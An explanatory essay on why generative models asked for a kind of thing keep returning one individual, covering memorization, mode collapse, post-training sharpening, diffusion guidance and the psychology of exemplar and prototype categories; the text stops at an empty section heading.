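# Why generative models asked for a kind of thing often return one particular individual

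## The question: a description that many things fit, and one thing that comes back

A generative model is a program that produces text or pictures in response to a written instruction, called a prompt, after training on a very large collection of existing text or pictures. Many prompts are category requests, which describe a kind of thing, such as a dog on a beach, a story, or the name of a tree, and leave open which one to produce. Thousands of outputs would satisfy such a request, yet a model that receives it repeatedly often returns one individual, or a handful of them, most of the time, a concentration called collapse.

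He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, found that the keywords "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, told four language models to "write a story" and repeatedly got stories with a lighthouse, often with a keeper called Elias. Mario's source is obvious, but Elias matches no famous character, so the two results may have different causes. A model might be reproducing something it stored in training, giving the most ordinary example of the kind, following a habit from a later stage of training, or correctly inferring what the user had in mind.

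### Some sloop, or a certain sloop

Whether Mario is a good answer depends on what the user wanted, and the words of the prompt leave that open. The philosopher W. V. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, studied the ambiguity with the sentence "I want a sloop". The speaker may have a certain boat in mind. Or the speaker may want "mere relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop will do. Quine called the first sense relational and the second notional, and wrote them like this ($\exists x$ means "there is an $x$ such that"):

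- Relational: $\exists x\,(x \text{ is a sloop, and I wish that I have } x)$
- Notional: $\text{I wish that } \exists x\,(x \text{ is a sloop, and I have } x)$

The relational formula puts "there is a sloop" outside the wish, so some actual boat has to be the one wanted. The notional formula puts it inside, so the wish could be sincere even if nobody had ever built a sloop. Quine's other examples follow the same pattern. A sportsman hunting lions in Africa is usually after any lion, but the relational reading fits a man tracking a particular one, such as a lion that escaped from a circus. Someone who wishes for a president may have a candidate in mind, or may only want that form of government.

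Quine attributed the ambiguity to two senses of the verb. Cohen (2008), in teaching notes on the paper, objected that it looks more like a syntactic difference in the scope of "there is". The dispute hardly matters for prompts, because on either view the English sentence doesn't show which reading the speaker intends. Romance languages can show it. As Quine pointed out, the mood of the verb in "a dog that talks" depends on whether the speaker is looking for a certain talking dog or any talking dog would do.

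A category request is notional, meaning that any member of the category fulfils it. But whoever fulfils it has to supply a particular member, just as a boatyard asked for a sloop has to deliver a particular sloop. We therefore can't detect collapse from a single answer. Mario is a video-game plumber, so a picture of him is a correct reply to a request for one. The oddity appears only when many people make the same request, or one person makes it many times, and Mario keeps turning up.

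The notional reading determines which answers are valid but not how often each should appear. Two natural standards for that are the range of valid answers and the proportions in the training data, and they can conflict. If most video-game plumbers on the internet are Mario, a model that draws him most of the time is faithful to its data, but its outputs are much less varied than the category allows.

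### What comes back

"Individual" here covers several kinds of thing. It can be a single file. Given the name of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, the image generator Stable Diffusion can return a grainy, slightly shifted copy of one photograph from its training set, although many other pictures of her would have fit the prompt. It can also be a character, such as Mario. He et al. compare such characters to general concepts because they can appear in many poses and sizes, so every picture may be new while the figure stays the same. The term also covers looser cases such as Elias, a stock invention with a name, a job and a workplace, whose story changes from one telling to the next.

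Sometimes models return a narrower kind rather than an individual. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 language models to name a tree, and 95% of the answers were "oak". In Quine's terms this answer is still notional, because it leaves open which oak. The answers still concentrate in the same way, though, and one-word answers are by far the easiest to count.

These differences affect what can serve as evidence. Researchers can compare a copied photograph with its original, but for a character they have to ask whether viewers recognise him. Elias has no known original, so they can only rely on word counts and a search through whatever training data the developers have published.

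### How a language model chooses a word

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares choosing the next token to throwing a dart. A line of length one is divided into pieces, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. The dart lands at a random point on the line. The program adds the token whose piece was hit, then repeats the calculation with the longer text.

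The random draw used to pick a word carries no information about language, so it can't cause collapse. If a thousand draws keep landing on "oak", the model gave "oak" a very high probability, and we need to explain how that probability got so high.

One way is a setting called temperature, $T$, which the operator applies just before the model picks a token at random. It raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose three candidate words have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At $T = 0.5$ each probability is squared, giving 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which rescale to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The most probable word has become more probable, and the others less. Any step with that effect is called sharpening. At a temperature close to zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time.

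Unlike single words, long stories should rarely repeat word for word, even where collapse is severe. If the most probable token has probability 0.45 at every step, an unbroken run of seven top choices comes up only about once in 270 attempts. The repetition is instead in a name or a setting, chosen at a few points where one option is much more probable than the rest.

These probabilities come from training. In pretraining, a computer goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's parameters (175 billion in GPT-3, a model from 2020) in small steps to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next. A high probability after pretraining therefore reflects what is common in that sort of text, not what is true or what would make a good reply.

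Post-training comes afterwards and turns a continuer of documents into an assistant. Developers first train the model on sample answers, which is supervised fine-tuning. Then they optimise it on preferences or rewards: people, or a program trained to imitate their judgments, score its answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A second term in the objective penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. Aboulalaâ gives the distribution that this procedure aims at,

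$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this step, $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If all stories earned the same reward, their relative odds would stay as they were. But with a weak penalty small differences in reward matter a great deal. With $\beta = 0.1$, two stories that were equally likely before end up at odds of roughly 148 to 1 if one of them scores half a point higher. Real training only approaches this optimum. Still, the formula shows that nobody has to want collapse for it to happen; a slight and consistent preference is enough.

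If the reward favours answers that were already likely, post-training makes them even more likely, which is called sharpening. If the reward favours an answer that was rare, post-training can make it the most common one.

### How an image generator turns noise into a picture

Stable Diffusion and many other image generators are diffusion models. Aboulalaâ explains them with a set of 500 cat pictures. Training begins by spoiling the pictures: the computer adds a little random noise to each, again and again, for perhaps a thousand steps, until only noise is left. At step $t$ the spoiled picture is

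$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $x_0$ is the original, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero as the steps go on. A neural network sees the spoiled picture and learns to estimate the noise in it. To make a new picture, the program starts from fresh noise with no cat underneath, removes a little of what the network takes to be noise, and repeats. If all goes well, the result is a cat that never existed. For pictures on request, the network also receives a caption at every step, both in training and in use.

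The starting noise plays much the same role as the dart. Different noise should produce different pictures, so when a hundred different starts all produce Mario, the cause must be what the network learned or how strongly the program applies the caption.

That strength is adjustable. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the usual method. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the caption ($\epsilon_c$) and once with an empty caption ($\epsilon_\varnothing$), and the program exaggerates the difference:

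$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing).$$

At $w = 1$ this is the captioned estimate, and a larger $w$ pushes the picture harder towards the prompt. Ho and Salimans presented the method as a way to trade diversity for quality, and likened this type of guidance to sampling text at low temperature. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) gives an idealised account of this loss of diversity, in which guidance locally weights each picture by the probability of the caption given that picture, raised to the power $w$. If the caption suits one picture twice as well as another, this multiplies the better match's relative weight by 2 at $w = 1$ and by 32 at $w = 5$. Mario presumably suits "videogame, plumber" better than an unknown man with a wrench does, so a high $w$ increases his advantage.

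### Memorization, mode collapse and typicality

People use these three words for the same outputs, but one refers to what a model has kept from its training, another to how varied its outputs are, and the third to how people judge the members of a category.

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay for copyright lawyers, defines memorization strictly. A model has memorized a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. Memorization happens during training, and what is memorized stays in the parameters whether or not the model ever outputs a copy. The Lotz photograph meets this definition. Pictures of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford don't, on Cooper and Grimmelmann's account, because the training data contained no such scene; the model combined what it had learned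 about Vader with what it had learned about accidents. This definition is too narrow for category requests because it excludes Mario in a new pose. A wider definition also covers recurring figures, so a model that can draw Vader recognisably in any setting has memorized Vader, even if it hasn't memorized any single picture of him.

A model can reproduce a training text without having memorized it, because some text is easy to guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training passages with similar passages that the model can't have seen. On Wikipedia, the language model OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token endings of unseen passages about 24% as often as endings from its training data. It must have guessed the unseen endings, so only reproduction of training passages above that rate is evidence of memorization.

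Mode collapse means that a model's outputs, taken together, vary much less than the valid answers or the training data, so it can't be seen in a single output. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how this hides the problem during reinforcement learning, the reward-driven part of post-training. Each answer scores well and the average reward rises, and only a measure taken across many answers would detect the loss of variety. Typicality is how good an example of its category people judge a member to be, and it doesn't depend on generative models. For example, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

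Memorization, collapse and typicality can each occur without the other two. Cooper and colleagues found that for the language model Llama 3.1 70B, continuations of book passages can count as memorized at probabilities as low as $10^{-27}$, so low that no feasible number of attempts would produce them. Elias seems to be a case of collapse alone, since he isn't copied from any known text, and Hamilton and Mimno found his name rare in published fiction and in web data. (Whether a few thousand post-training stories count as a source for him is a harder question.) Typicality would occur alone if the cat model drew a plain domestic cat that no one had ever photographed, and a different one at the next request.

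In practice they tend to occur together. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on artificial strings whose rules they controlled. They found that the models memorized strings made of common parts first, even when every training string was unique. The models were already overproducing the common parts before they reproduced whole strings. However, several earlier studies of language models found that rare or atypical texts were overrepresented among the memorized ones, so the relation is not settled. "Prototypical" here means "built from frequent pieces", which may not match what people judge to be typical.

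### Four explanations

The retrieval account holds that a request for a kind of thing acts as a cue, and the model returns a stored exemplar that fits it. Mario is a natural example. If this account is right, the training data must contain an item, or a figure seen in many items, that the output recognisably resembles. An explanation based on typicality doesn't require such an item. It holds that the model has learned what trees are like in general, or what people say about them, and answers "oak" because oak is the best example. In a related dispute, psychologists have long disagreed about whether people represent a category by remembering its members (exemplar theories) or by keeping a summary of them (prototype theories).

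Sharpening in post-training explains how strongly a model's answers concentrate, but it explains little about which answer they concentrate on. It can make a slightly more likely answer almost the only one, but something else has to make that answer more likely in the first place. The answer could be a stored character as easily as a typical tree, so this account only partly competes with the first two. If sharpening contributes, the same model should give more varied answers before post-training than after. Researchers can test this on models such as OLMo, whose developers publish the intermediate stages.

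The remaining possibility is that the model is right to return Mario because the user wanted him, in Quine's relational sense, and described him instead of naming him. Whether that is a sensible guess depends on how many people want Mario and how likely they are to type "videogame, plumber". That likelihood should be low, since his name is shorter and more reliable. But the image generator DALL·E 3 blocked requests that named him, which gave people who wanted Mario a good reason to describe him. Even if the guess is often right, drawing Mario every time is justified only if nearly everyone who types those words wants him. Only a weaker version of this explanation can apply to Elias. Hardly anyone who types "write a story" has a lighthouse keeper in mind, but many may want something short, gentle and inoffensive, and catering to them would already rule out a large share of the stories a model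 could tell.

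## People asked to invent an animal: what exemplar and prototype theories predict

In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to imagine and draw an animal from another planet. Nearly all their creatures were symmetrical and had limbs and sense organs, such as legs and eyes. This was true even when Ward told people to use their wildest imagination.

Ward had asked people for a kind of thing, and their answers varied far less than the request allowed. By then psychologists had been arguing for about two decades over what people store when they learn a category. Prototype theory and exemplar theory explain such answers differently and lead to different predictions about generative models.

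### What a person keeps after seeing many birds

According to prototype theory, someone who has seen many birds keeps a summary of them, called a prototype. *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning* (Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths, 2024) explains that this summary has the same structure as a bird, with features that are frequent, average or otherwise representative. A new animal counts as a bird if it is closer to the bird prototype than to any other. Michael Posner and Steven Keele supported this idea in 1968 with an experiment in which people learned to sort distorted versions of a few dot patterns. The participants later sorted the original patterns, which they had never seen, about as well as the distortions they had studied. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch extended the idea to everyday categories, where people readily judge some members to be better examples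 than others.

In exemplar theory, which Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978, people remember the birds themselves rather than a summary of them. They compare a new animal with all the remembered birds, giving more weight to those it resembles. One advantage is that remembered members show how much a category varies. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, give the example of a sphere halfway in size between a basketball and a watermelon. It is more likely to be a watermelon, because watermelons vary more in size. A person who remembered only the average size of each would have no reason to prefer either.

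Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model (1986) is the best-known mathematical version of exemplar theory. It computes the similarity $s$ between a new item and a stored one as

$$s = e^{-c\,d}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two items, which grows with the differences between their features and with the attention a person pays to those features. The sensitivity $c$ determines how quickly similarity falls as distance grows, and $e$ is the constant 2.718. Identical items have $d = 0$ and $s = 1$. With $c = 2$, similarity drops to 0.135 at distance 1 and to 0.018 at distance 2. To sort a new item, the model adds up its similarities to the stored members of each category. The probability of answering "category A" is A's share of the total:

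$$P(A) = \frac{\sum_{j \in A} e^{-c d_j}}{\sum_{\text{all } j} e^{-c d_j}}.$$

Medin and Schaffer designed an experiment for which this sort of calculation and a comparison with prototypes give different predictions, as described in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026). People learned to sort nine geometric figures that differed in form, size, colour and position, with two options for each. With the options written as 1 and 0, category A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The most typical A figure would be 1111. Since 1110 shares three features with it and 1010 only two, prototype theory predicts that people will find 1110 easier to sort.

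But 1010 differs by one feature from two other members of A and from no member of B, while 1110 differs by one feature from one other member of A and from two members of B. If every mismatch counts as a distance of 1 and $c = 2$, Nosofsky's formula gives a 96% chance of sorting 1010 correctly and an 81% chance for 1110. People did sort 1010 more accurately.

According to Zubek and Kuncheva, J. David Smith and John Paul Minda doubted in 2000 that this settled much about ordinary categories. They objected that more than 30 experiments had used the same nine-item design, which, unlike most everyday categories such as birds and tools, is small, ambiguous and hard to learn. In one of the experiments, only 36 of 96 participants ever got through all nine items without a mistake, despite 32 attempts.

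Older evidence fitted prototypes better. In 1977 Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth had 108 people learn to assign fictional individuals to clubs from cards that gave their age, education and marital status. MacLellan and colleagues report that people were most accurate on the card that matched a club's prototype, even if they hadn't seen it during training. People were more likely to recognise a card they had seen ten times than one they had seen once, but were no better at saying which club it belonged to. If repetition helps people remember an item without making it count for more in their idea of the category, then it is wrong to weight items by how often people have seen them, at least for sorting.

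### From sorting to producing

Producing a member of a category is the reverse of classifying one, and Jern and Kemp (2013) point out in *A probabilistic account of exemplar and category generation* that it takes more knowledge. If all Greek salads contain olives and no Caesar salads do, knowing this is enough to tell the two apart but not to make a Greek salad.

The simplest way to get a new item out of an exemplar model is to pick a stored item and change it a little. Jern and Kemp call this copy-and-tweak. When the items are points in a space, it is the same as drawing at random from a sum of bell curves, one around each stored item. Prototype theory, at its simplest, has a single bell curve around the average:

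$$p_{\text{prototype}}(x) = N(x;\,\mu,\sigma^2), \qquad p_{\text{exemplar}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N(x;\,x_i,h^2).$$

$N$ stands for a bell curve with the centre and spread given after the semicolon. The average member is $\mu$, the spread of the category is $\sigma$, the $n$ stored items are $x_1$ to $x_n$, and $h$ is the usual size of a tweak. (A diffusion model that fitted its training pictures perfectly would follow a formula much like the exemplar one.)

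Not every stored item suits a given description, however, and some individuals turn up in memory many times. A natural extension is to choose individual $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{n_i\,e^{-c\,d_i}}{\sum_j n_j\,e^{-c\,d_j}},$$

where $n_i$ is now the number of stored views of that individual and $d_i$ is its distance from the description. Suppose that $c = 2$ and that memory holds 900 views of one famous character, who fits the description imperfectly, at distance 1. It also holds 100 other characters who fit it perfectly, each seen once. The famous character has a weight of $900 \times 0.135$, or about 122. The perfect fits have a weight of 1 each, which makes 100 in total. So the famous character wins about 55% of the time, and each of the better answers comes up about once in 220 requests.

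The outcome depends heavily on the numbers:

| Change to the example | Famous character's share |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Sensitivity $c = 1$ | 77% |
| Sensitivity $c = 3$ | 31% |
| 10 perfect fits instead of 100 | 92% |
| 1,000 perfect fits instead of 100 | 11% |
| Probabilities squared and rescaled (temperature 0.5) | 99% |

The last row shows sharpening. Squaring the probabilities gives nearly all of the total to the option that had 55%, because the other 45% is split into a hundred small probabilities that become negligible when squared.

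### What people do when they invent

Ward's first results don't show whether people started from a particular animal or from a general idea of what animals are like. His group later asked 71 students to draw alien animals, took the drawings away, and asked what had influenced them. Forty-five (63%) named at least one specific Earth animal. Judges rated those students' creatures as less original than the others', at 3.2 versus 4.3 on a seven-point scale.

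The researchers also asked 30 other students to list animals, to find out which ones come to mind most readily. The animals that many students listed, and listed early, tended to be the ones that the inventors had used, with a correlation of 0.68. Separate ratings of how typical each animal was had no correlation with its use (−0.01), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people begin with the best example of a category. How easily an animal came to mind mattered, and typicality ratings evidently don't measure that. Humans were the one big exception. Only one of the 30 students listed them, but 12 of the 71 inventors had used them, more than for any other species.

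Instructions only partly reduced this habit. When the group ran a similar experiment with alien fruit, 66% of students relied on a known fruit or plant. The share fell only to 62% when students were asked to be creative, and to 48% when they were told not to feel bound by what fruit is like on Earth.

These reports are limited evidence because the students were describing their own thinking after the fact, and most of them named a kind of animal rather than a particular one they had met. Someone who starts from "dog" may well be using a prototype. The students who mentioned no Earth animal were also about as likely as the rest to draw something symmetrical with limbs and sense organs, so general knowledge of animals must have been enough to produce those features.

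Unintended copying is closer to retrieving a single stored item. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy (1989) had people in groups of four take turns naming members of a category. The categories were sports, musical instruments, clothes and four-legged animals, and each person gave four ideas for each, according to Southern Methodist University, where Brown worked. Afterwards, everyone tried to recall their own contributions and then to think of ones that nobody had mentioned. People presented someone else's idea as their own in 3 to 9% of cases, according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018).

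Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, cite many replications of copying above the chance rate, but note that Brown and Murphy required a fixed number of answers, so some people may have knowingly given someone else's idea to reach it. Marsh and Bower (1993), in *Eliciting cryptomnesia*, found substantially more copying when people searched for words in puzzles than Brown and Murphy had found with categories. *In Search of Inadvertent Plagiarism* (1998) found that people who were trying to be original repeated real category members above the chance rate, but not fictitious ones. Perhaps hearing "cello" makes an already familiar instrument easier to recall, while seeing a made-up one once leaves too little memory to retrieve.

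So a single exposure can make an item more likely to come back, but a copying rate below 10% is far from collapse. People could also remember at least some of what others had said and reject it when it came to mind, which language models often can't do. A language model that receives the same prompt in a hundred separate conversations has no record of its earlier answers, so it can't deliberately avoid repeating them.

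### New members from old parts

Jern and Kemp's experiments are the best evidence against copy-and-tweak. They showed 30 students a set of cards, each with the "genome" of a flu virus written as four letters in a ring. The four positions formed two pairs, and each pair of positions had its own set of four possible letter pairs, which made 16 genomes possible. The students saw eight of them. Each student then drew three guesses at a strain that was likely to exist but wasn't on the cards.

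Of these guesses, 57% were among the eight missing combinations. The 16 letters in use allow about 65,000 arrangements, and no guess outside those eight came up more than twice. In a second experiment, with another 30 students, some pairs appeared more often than others. Missing combinations again made up 57% of the guesses, and the most common guess joined the two most frequent pairs.

A program that copied a card and changed individual letters modeled the students poorly. It produced far too few of the missing combinations and, in the second experiment, produced many broken ones more often than the students did. The students apparently worked in whole pairs. Graphics tablets recorded the order in which they wrote, and they finished one pair before starting the other in 77% of answers in the first experiment and 88% in the second, compared with 33% expected by chance. They also rated an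 unseen combination of familiar pairs as more plausible than a familiar card with one letter changed, although the altered card was closer to something they had seen.

An exemplar theorist could reply that people copy a card and swap whole parts, but Jern and Kemp answer that this would amount to their own theory. A better reply is that the task ruled out returning a stored item, which is the behaviour exemplar theory explains best. The students had to avoid the cards they had seen, and those cards stayed on the table while they worked, so nobody could repeat one by accident.

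The experiments suggest that a recurring individual in a generative model's output, such as Elias, may combine common parts without having a single source, a possibility both theories leave out. If a language model chose a character's name, job and workplace separately, and the most likely option for each had an 80% chance, the same combination would appear in 51% of stories ($0.8^3$).

### Five predictions for generative models

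None of these psychologists made predictions about image generators or language models. The five predictions that follow extrapolate from the exemplar formula by treating the prompt as the description and the training data as the stored views. They could fail because the analogy is poor, even if exemplar theory is right about people. Prototype theory instead predicts that outputs should scatter around a typical centre and need not resemble any particular training item.

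If a model picks a stored item and varies it slightly, its outputs should lie close to stored items, with gaps in between. Any two pictures of plumbers have a lot in common, so a fair test compares both the outputs and real pictures the model has never seen with the training data. The outputs support the exemplar account only if they are closer to the training data than the unseen pictures are. The test gets weaker as the variations get larger, because large variations fill the gaps.

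*Frequency.* Among individuals that fit equally well, the one with the most stored views should win. It can even beat a better fit: individual $a$ is ahead of individual $b$ whenever

$$\ln\frac{n_a}{n_b} > c\,(d_a - d_b).$$

With $c = 2$, a character seen 900 times outweighs any single perfect fit seen once unless his distance from the description exceeds 3.4. However, frequent individuals also pull an average towards themselves, so a prototype of video-game plumbers would look much like Mario. To tell the theories apart, researchers have to check whether the output is recognisably Mario or a blend weighted towards him.

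Exemplar theory predicts that collapse will be worst when few stored members fit the prompt. In the example, cutting the number of perfect fits from 100 to 10 raised the famous character's share from 55% to 92%. On the prototype account, a small category gives a less reliable average, but there's no reason for that average to match one of the members. If a category has only one known member, the two theories predict the same thing.

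Exemplar theory predicts that if something blocks the most common answer, the next stored item should replace it. If the example also included a second character with 300 views, also at distance 1, he would start with 15% of the answers, and a filter that removed the famous character would raise his share to 29%. A prototype model would more likely produce an anonymous figure close to the same centre. The exemplar prediction depends on a strong runner-up. Without one, the answers should vary, each still close to something in the training data.

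*Timing.* The stored views come from pretraining, so collapse should be present before post-training begins, with the same individual already ahead. Sharpening can then raise its share of answers from 55% to 99%. If the eventual favourite was rare before post-training, retrieval from the pretraining data doesn't explain it. Prototype theory makes the same prediction about typical answers, so timing can only help to distinguish both theories from the explanation that the model acquired a habit later. Even that distinction is uncertain, because a model might also store the sample answers used in fine-tuning.

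### How the theories imitate each other

The most serious problem for any such test is that a model of either type can behave like the other. In Medin and Schaffer's design, people never studied the figure 1111, but the exemplar formula with $c = 2$ gives it a 93% chance of being sorted correctly, compared with 81% for 1110, which they did study. This is because 1111 differs by a single feature from four of the five stored members of A. Exemplar theory, which has no prototypes, therefore predicts that people will do well on an unseen prototype, so Posner and Keele's result doesn't distinguish between the two theories.

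Mathematically, exemplar and prototype theories are two ends of a scale. Zubek and Kuncheva say that they differ technically only in how many points represent a category. A prototype model uses one point, while an exemplar model uses one for each remembered member. Zhang and colleagues note that models in between represent a category by a handful of bell curves.

Researchers have faced the same problem with language models. In early 2026 Jasper Jian and Christopher Manning followed the training of GPT-2, a small language model. It learned to distinguish classes of verbs, such as "give" and "sell" from "go" and "walk", about 50 training steps before it learned to distinguish verbs within a class. They took this as a sign that the model learns abstractions first, especially since a simple learner based on word counts had learned in the opposite order.

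Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, then got both orders from learners that can't form abstractions at all. Their simulated learner keeps a separate tally for each of 71 verbs of the words that occur with it, and it shares nothing between verbs. It estimates the probability of word $t$ as

$$\hat P(t) = \frac{\text{count}(t) + k}{n + kV},$$

where $n$ is the number of words observed with that verb, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary (1,000 here), and $k$ is a number of imaginary sightings that each word starts with. When $k$ is small, the first few real sightings change the estimate a lot, and the peculiarities of single verbs show up at once. When $k$ is large, they barely register, and the small but consistent differences between classes become detectable first. With $k$ at 0.1 or below, knowledge of single verbs came first in at least 98% of runs. With $k = 1$,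 knowledge of classes came first in 70%.

This doesn't show that GPT-2 is a memorizer. The verbs in the simulations were artificial, and Houghton and Kapatsinski conclude only that the order of learning can't identify the kind of learner. They also doubt that the distinction between kinds of learner is well defined for neural networks. What a network learns about "give" includes the patterns that "give" shares with "sell", and the same parameters encode both, so the network may have no separate layer of general knowledge.

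Psychologists and neuroscientists have come to a similar view of the brain. In *How do we generalize?*, Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021) tried to decide whether people generalise from summaries or from separately stored memories. They agreed that both accounts, along with several others, are probably valid, and warned against inferring the mechanism from behaviour alone.

Accidental details can still help answer the narrower question of whether a particular output depends on a particular individual in the training data. Averaging over many plumbers keeps overalls and a wrench, but it should remove the letter on one character's cap or the odd crop of one photograph. If such details reappear together and nothing in the prompt called for them, the model must have kept something specific to that individual. Recombining common parts doesn't explain them either, unless the details are also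 common elsewhere.

The cleanest test would be to replace the 900 views of the famous character in the training data with one view each of 900 different characters whose average looked just like him. A prototype model's output would hardly change, because the average is the same. An exemplar model would stop returning the famous character and would return each of the new ones about once in 1,600 requests. Researchers can run this test on small models that they train themselves. For a large commercial generator, they usually have to rely on accidental details, counts of how often an individual appears in whatever training data is public, and what the generator returns when a filter blocks the favourite.

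## Diffusion models trained on image sets of known size

Outsiders rarely know how many pictures of a given character were used to train a commercial image generator. Researchers get around this by training small diffusion models themselves and comparing the outputs with every picture in the training set. Most use one of two public collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of ten kinds of thing, such as dogs, at 32 by 32 pixels. CelebA contains photographs of faces, which researchers often shrink to the same size.

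Diffusion models also suit a test of exemplar theory because an exact formula describes what such a model would do if it fitted its training pictures perfectly, and that formula is itself an exemplar model.

### A model that fits its pictures perfectly

Learning to estimate the noise in a spoiled picture comes to the same thing as learning to estimate the clean original. Usually several training pictures could have produced the noisy one. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is then an average of the training pictures, each weighted by the probability that it was the original. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, write this ideal denoiser as

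$$m_\sigma(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}.$$

Here $x$ is the noisy picture, $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the training pictures, $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, and the double bars stand for distance, calculated pixel by pixel. (In the version of the process given earlier, the original also fades as the noise grows, but rescaling turns one version into the other.)

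Nosofsky's generalized context model weights stored items in almost the same way as the ideal denoiser, except that the denoiser uses squared distance and replaces the sensitivity $c$ with $1/2\sigma^2$. Nosofsky's model adds up the weights to choose a category, while the denoiser uses them to blend pictures.

Suppose the training set contains two pictures of one pixel each, with values 0 and 1, and the noisy value is 0.4. At $\sigma = 1$, the picture at 0 has a weight of $e^{-0.08} = 0.923$ before rescaling, and the picture at 1 has a weight of $e^{-0.18} = 0.835$. The answer is $0.835/(0.923+0.835)$, or about 0.475, a blend of the two. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the weights are $e^{-8}$ and $e^{-18}$. The nearer picture counts about 22,000 times as much as the other, so the answer is about 0.00005, almost exactly the picture at 0.

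Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, derive the ideal denoiser's output at both extremes of noise, for a training set of any size. The denoiser starts with unlimited noise, where its output is the plain average of the whole training set, or what psychologists call a prototype. As the noise shrinks to nothing, its output becomes the single nearest training picture, or exemplar.

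To generate a picture, the program lowers the noise in steps and at each step moves the picture part of the way towards the denoiser's answer. If the noise halves each time, the picture moves half of the way. Starting from 0.4 at $\sigma = 1$, the one-pixel example goes like this:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Current value | Denoiser's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.475 |
| 0.5 | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| 0.25 | 0.438 | 0.269 |
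| 0.125 | 0.354 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0625 | 0.177 | 0.0000 |

The pixel changes little in the first two steps. Then, because it is slightly closer to 0 than to 1, it moves straight to 0. If it had started at 0.6, it would have ended at 1. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe this as positive feedback: as the unfinished picture gets closer to a training picture, the model gives that training picture more weight, which moves the unfinished picture closer still. With thousands of training pictures, every starting noise still leads to one of them in the same way, so an ideal diffusion model can only copy its training pictures.

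However, over many runs the ideal model copies its training pictures in their original proportions, so a picture that occurs once in a set of 1,000 comes back about once in 1,000 runs. A caption can change these proportions drastically. Kaiser and Kollmann note that the ideal denoiser for a conditional request averages only the training pictures that meet the condition. If 900 of the 1,000 pictures that fit a caption showed the same character, the ideal model would return that character 90% of the time, and if only one picture fitted, it would return that picture every time.

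### From copies to new pictures

Real networks approach this ideal only when the training set is small. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) reports training a standard diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and checking 10,000 of its outputs. The researchers counted an output as a copy if its nearest training picture was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. They found no copies with all 50,000 training pictures, almost none with 20,000 or 10,000, and a noticeable number with 5,000. When they cut the set to 1,000 and trained ten times longer, more than 90% of outputs were copies.

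The threshold depends on the size of the pictures and of the network. Gu and colleagues measured the largest training set for which at least 90% of outputs were copies. It was about 1,000 pictures at full size, a little over 4,000 at 16 by 16 pixels, and about 8,000 at 8 by 8, because smaller pictures take less room to store. Using two and a half times as many channels (the parallel feature maps in each layer) raised the full-size figure to about 5,000.

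The one-third rule also misses copies of any picture that appears twice in the training set. The nearest and second-nearest training pictures are then equally far from the generated one, so even a perfect copy doesn't count. This would be a serious problem for training sets collected from the web, where popular pictures appear many times.

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) investigated what a network does when it doesn't copy its training images. They removed duplicates from a set of faces, trained two networks on subsets with no pictures in common, and started both from the same noise. With up to 100 faces per subset, each network produced a near-copy of a face from its own subset. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled training faces but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the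 two networks produced nearly the same face, which no longer looked like anyone in either subset.

This is hard to explain as retrieval. If two networks share no stored faces, their outputs can match only because of something both subsets have in common, such as how faces vary in general. The outputs match when both networks start from the same noise, and different noise leads to different faces, so the match isn't collapse.

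### Why real models mostly don't copy

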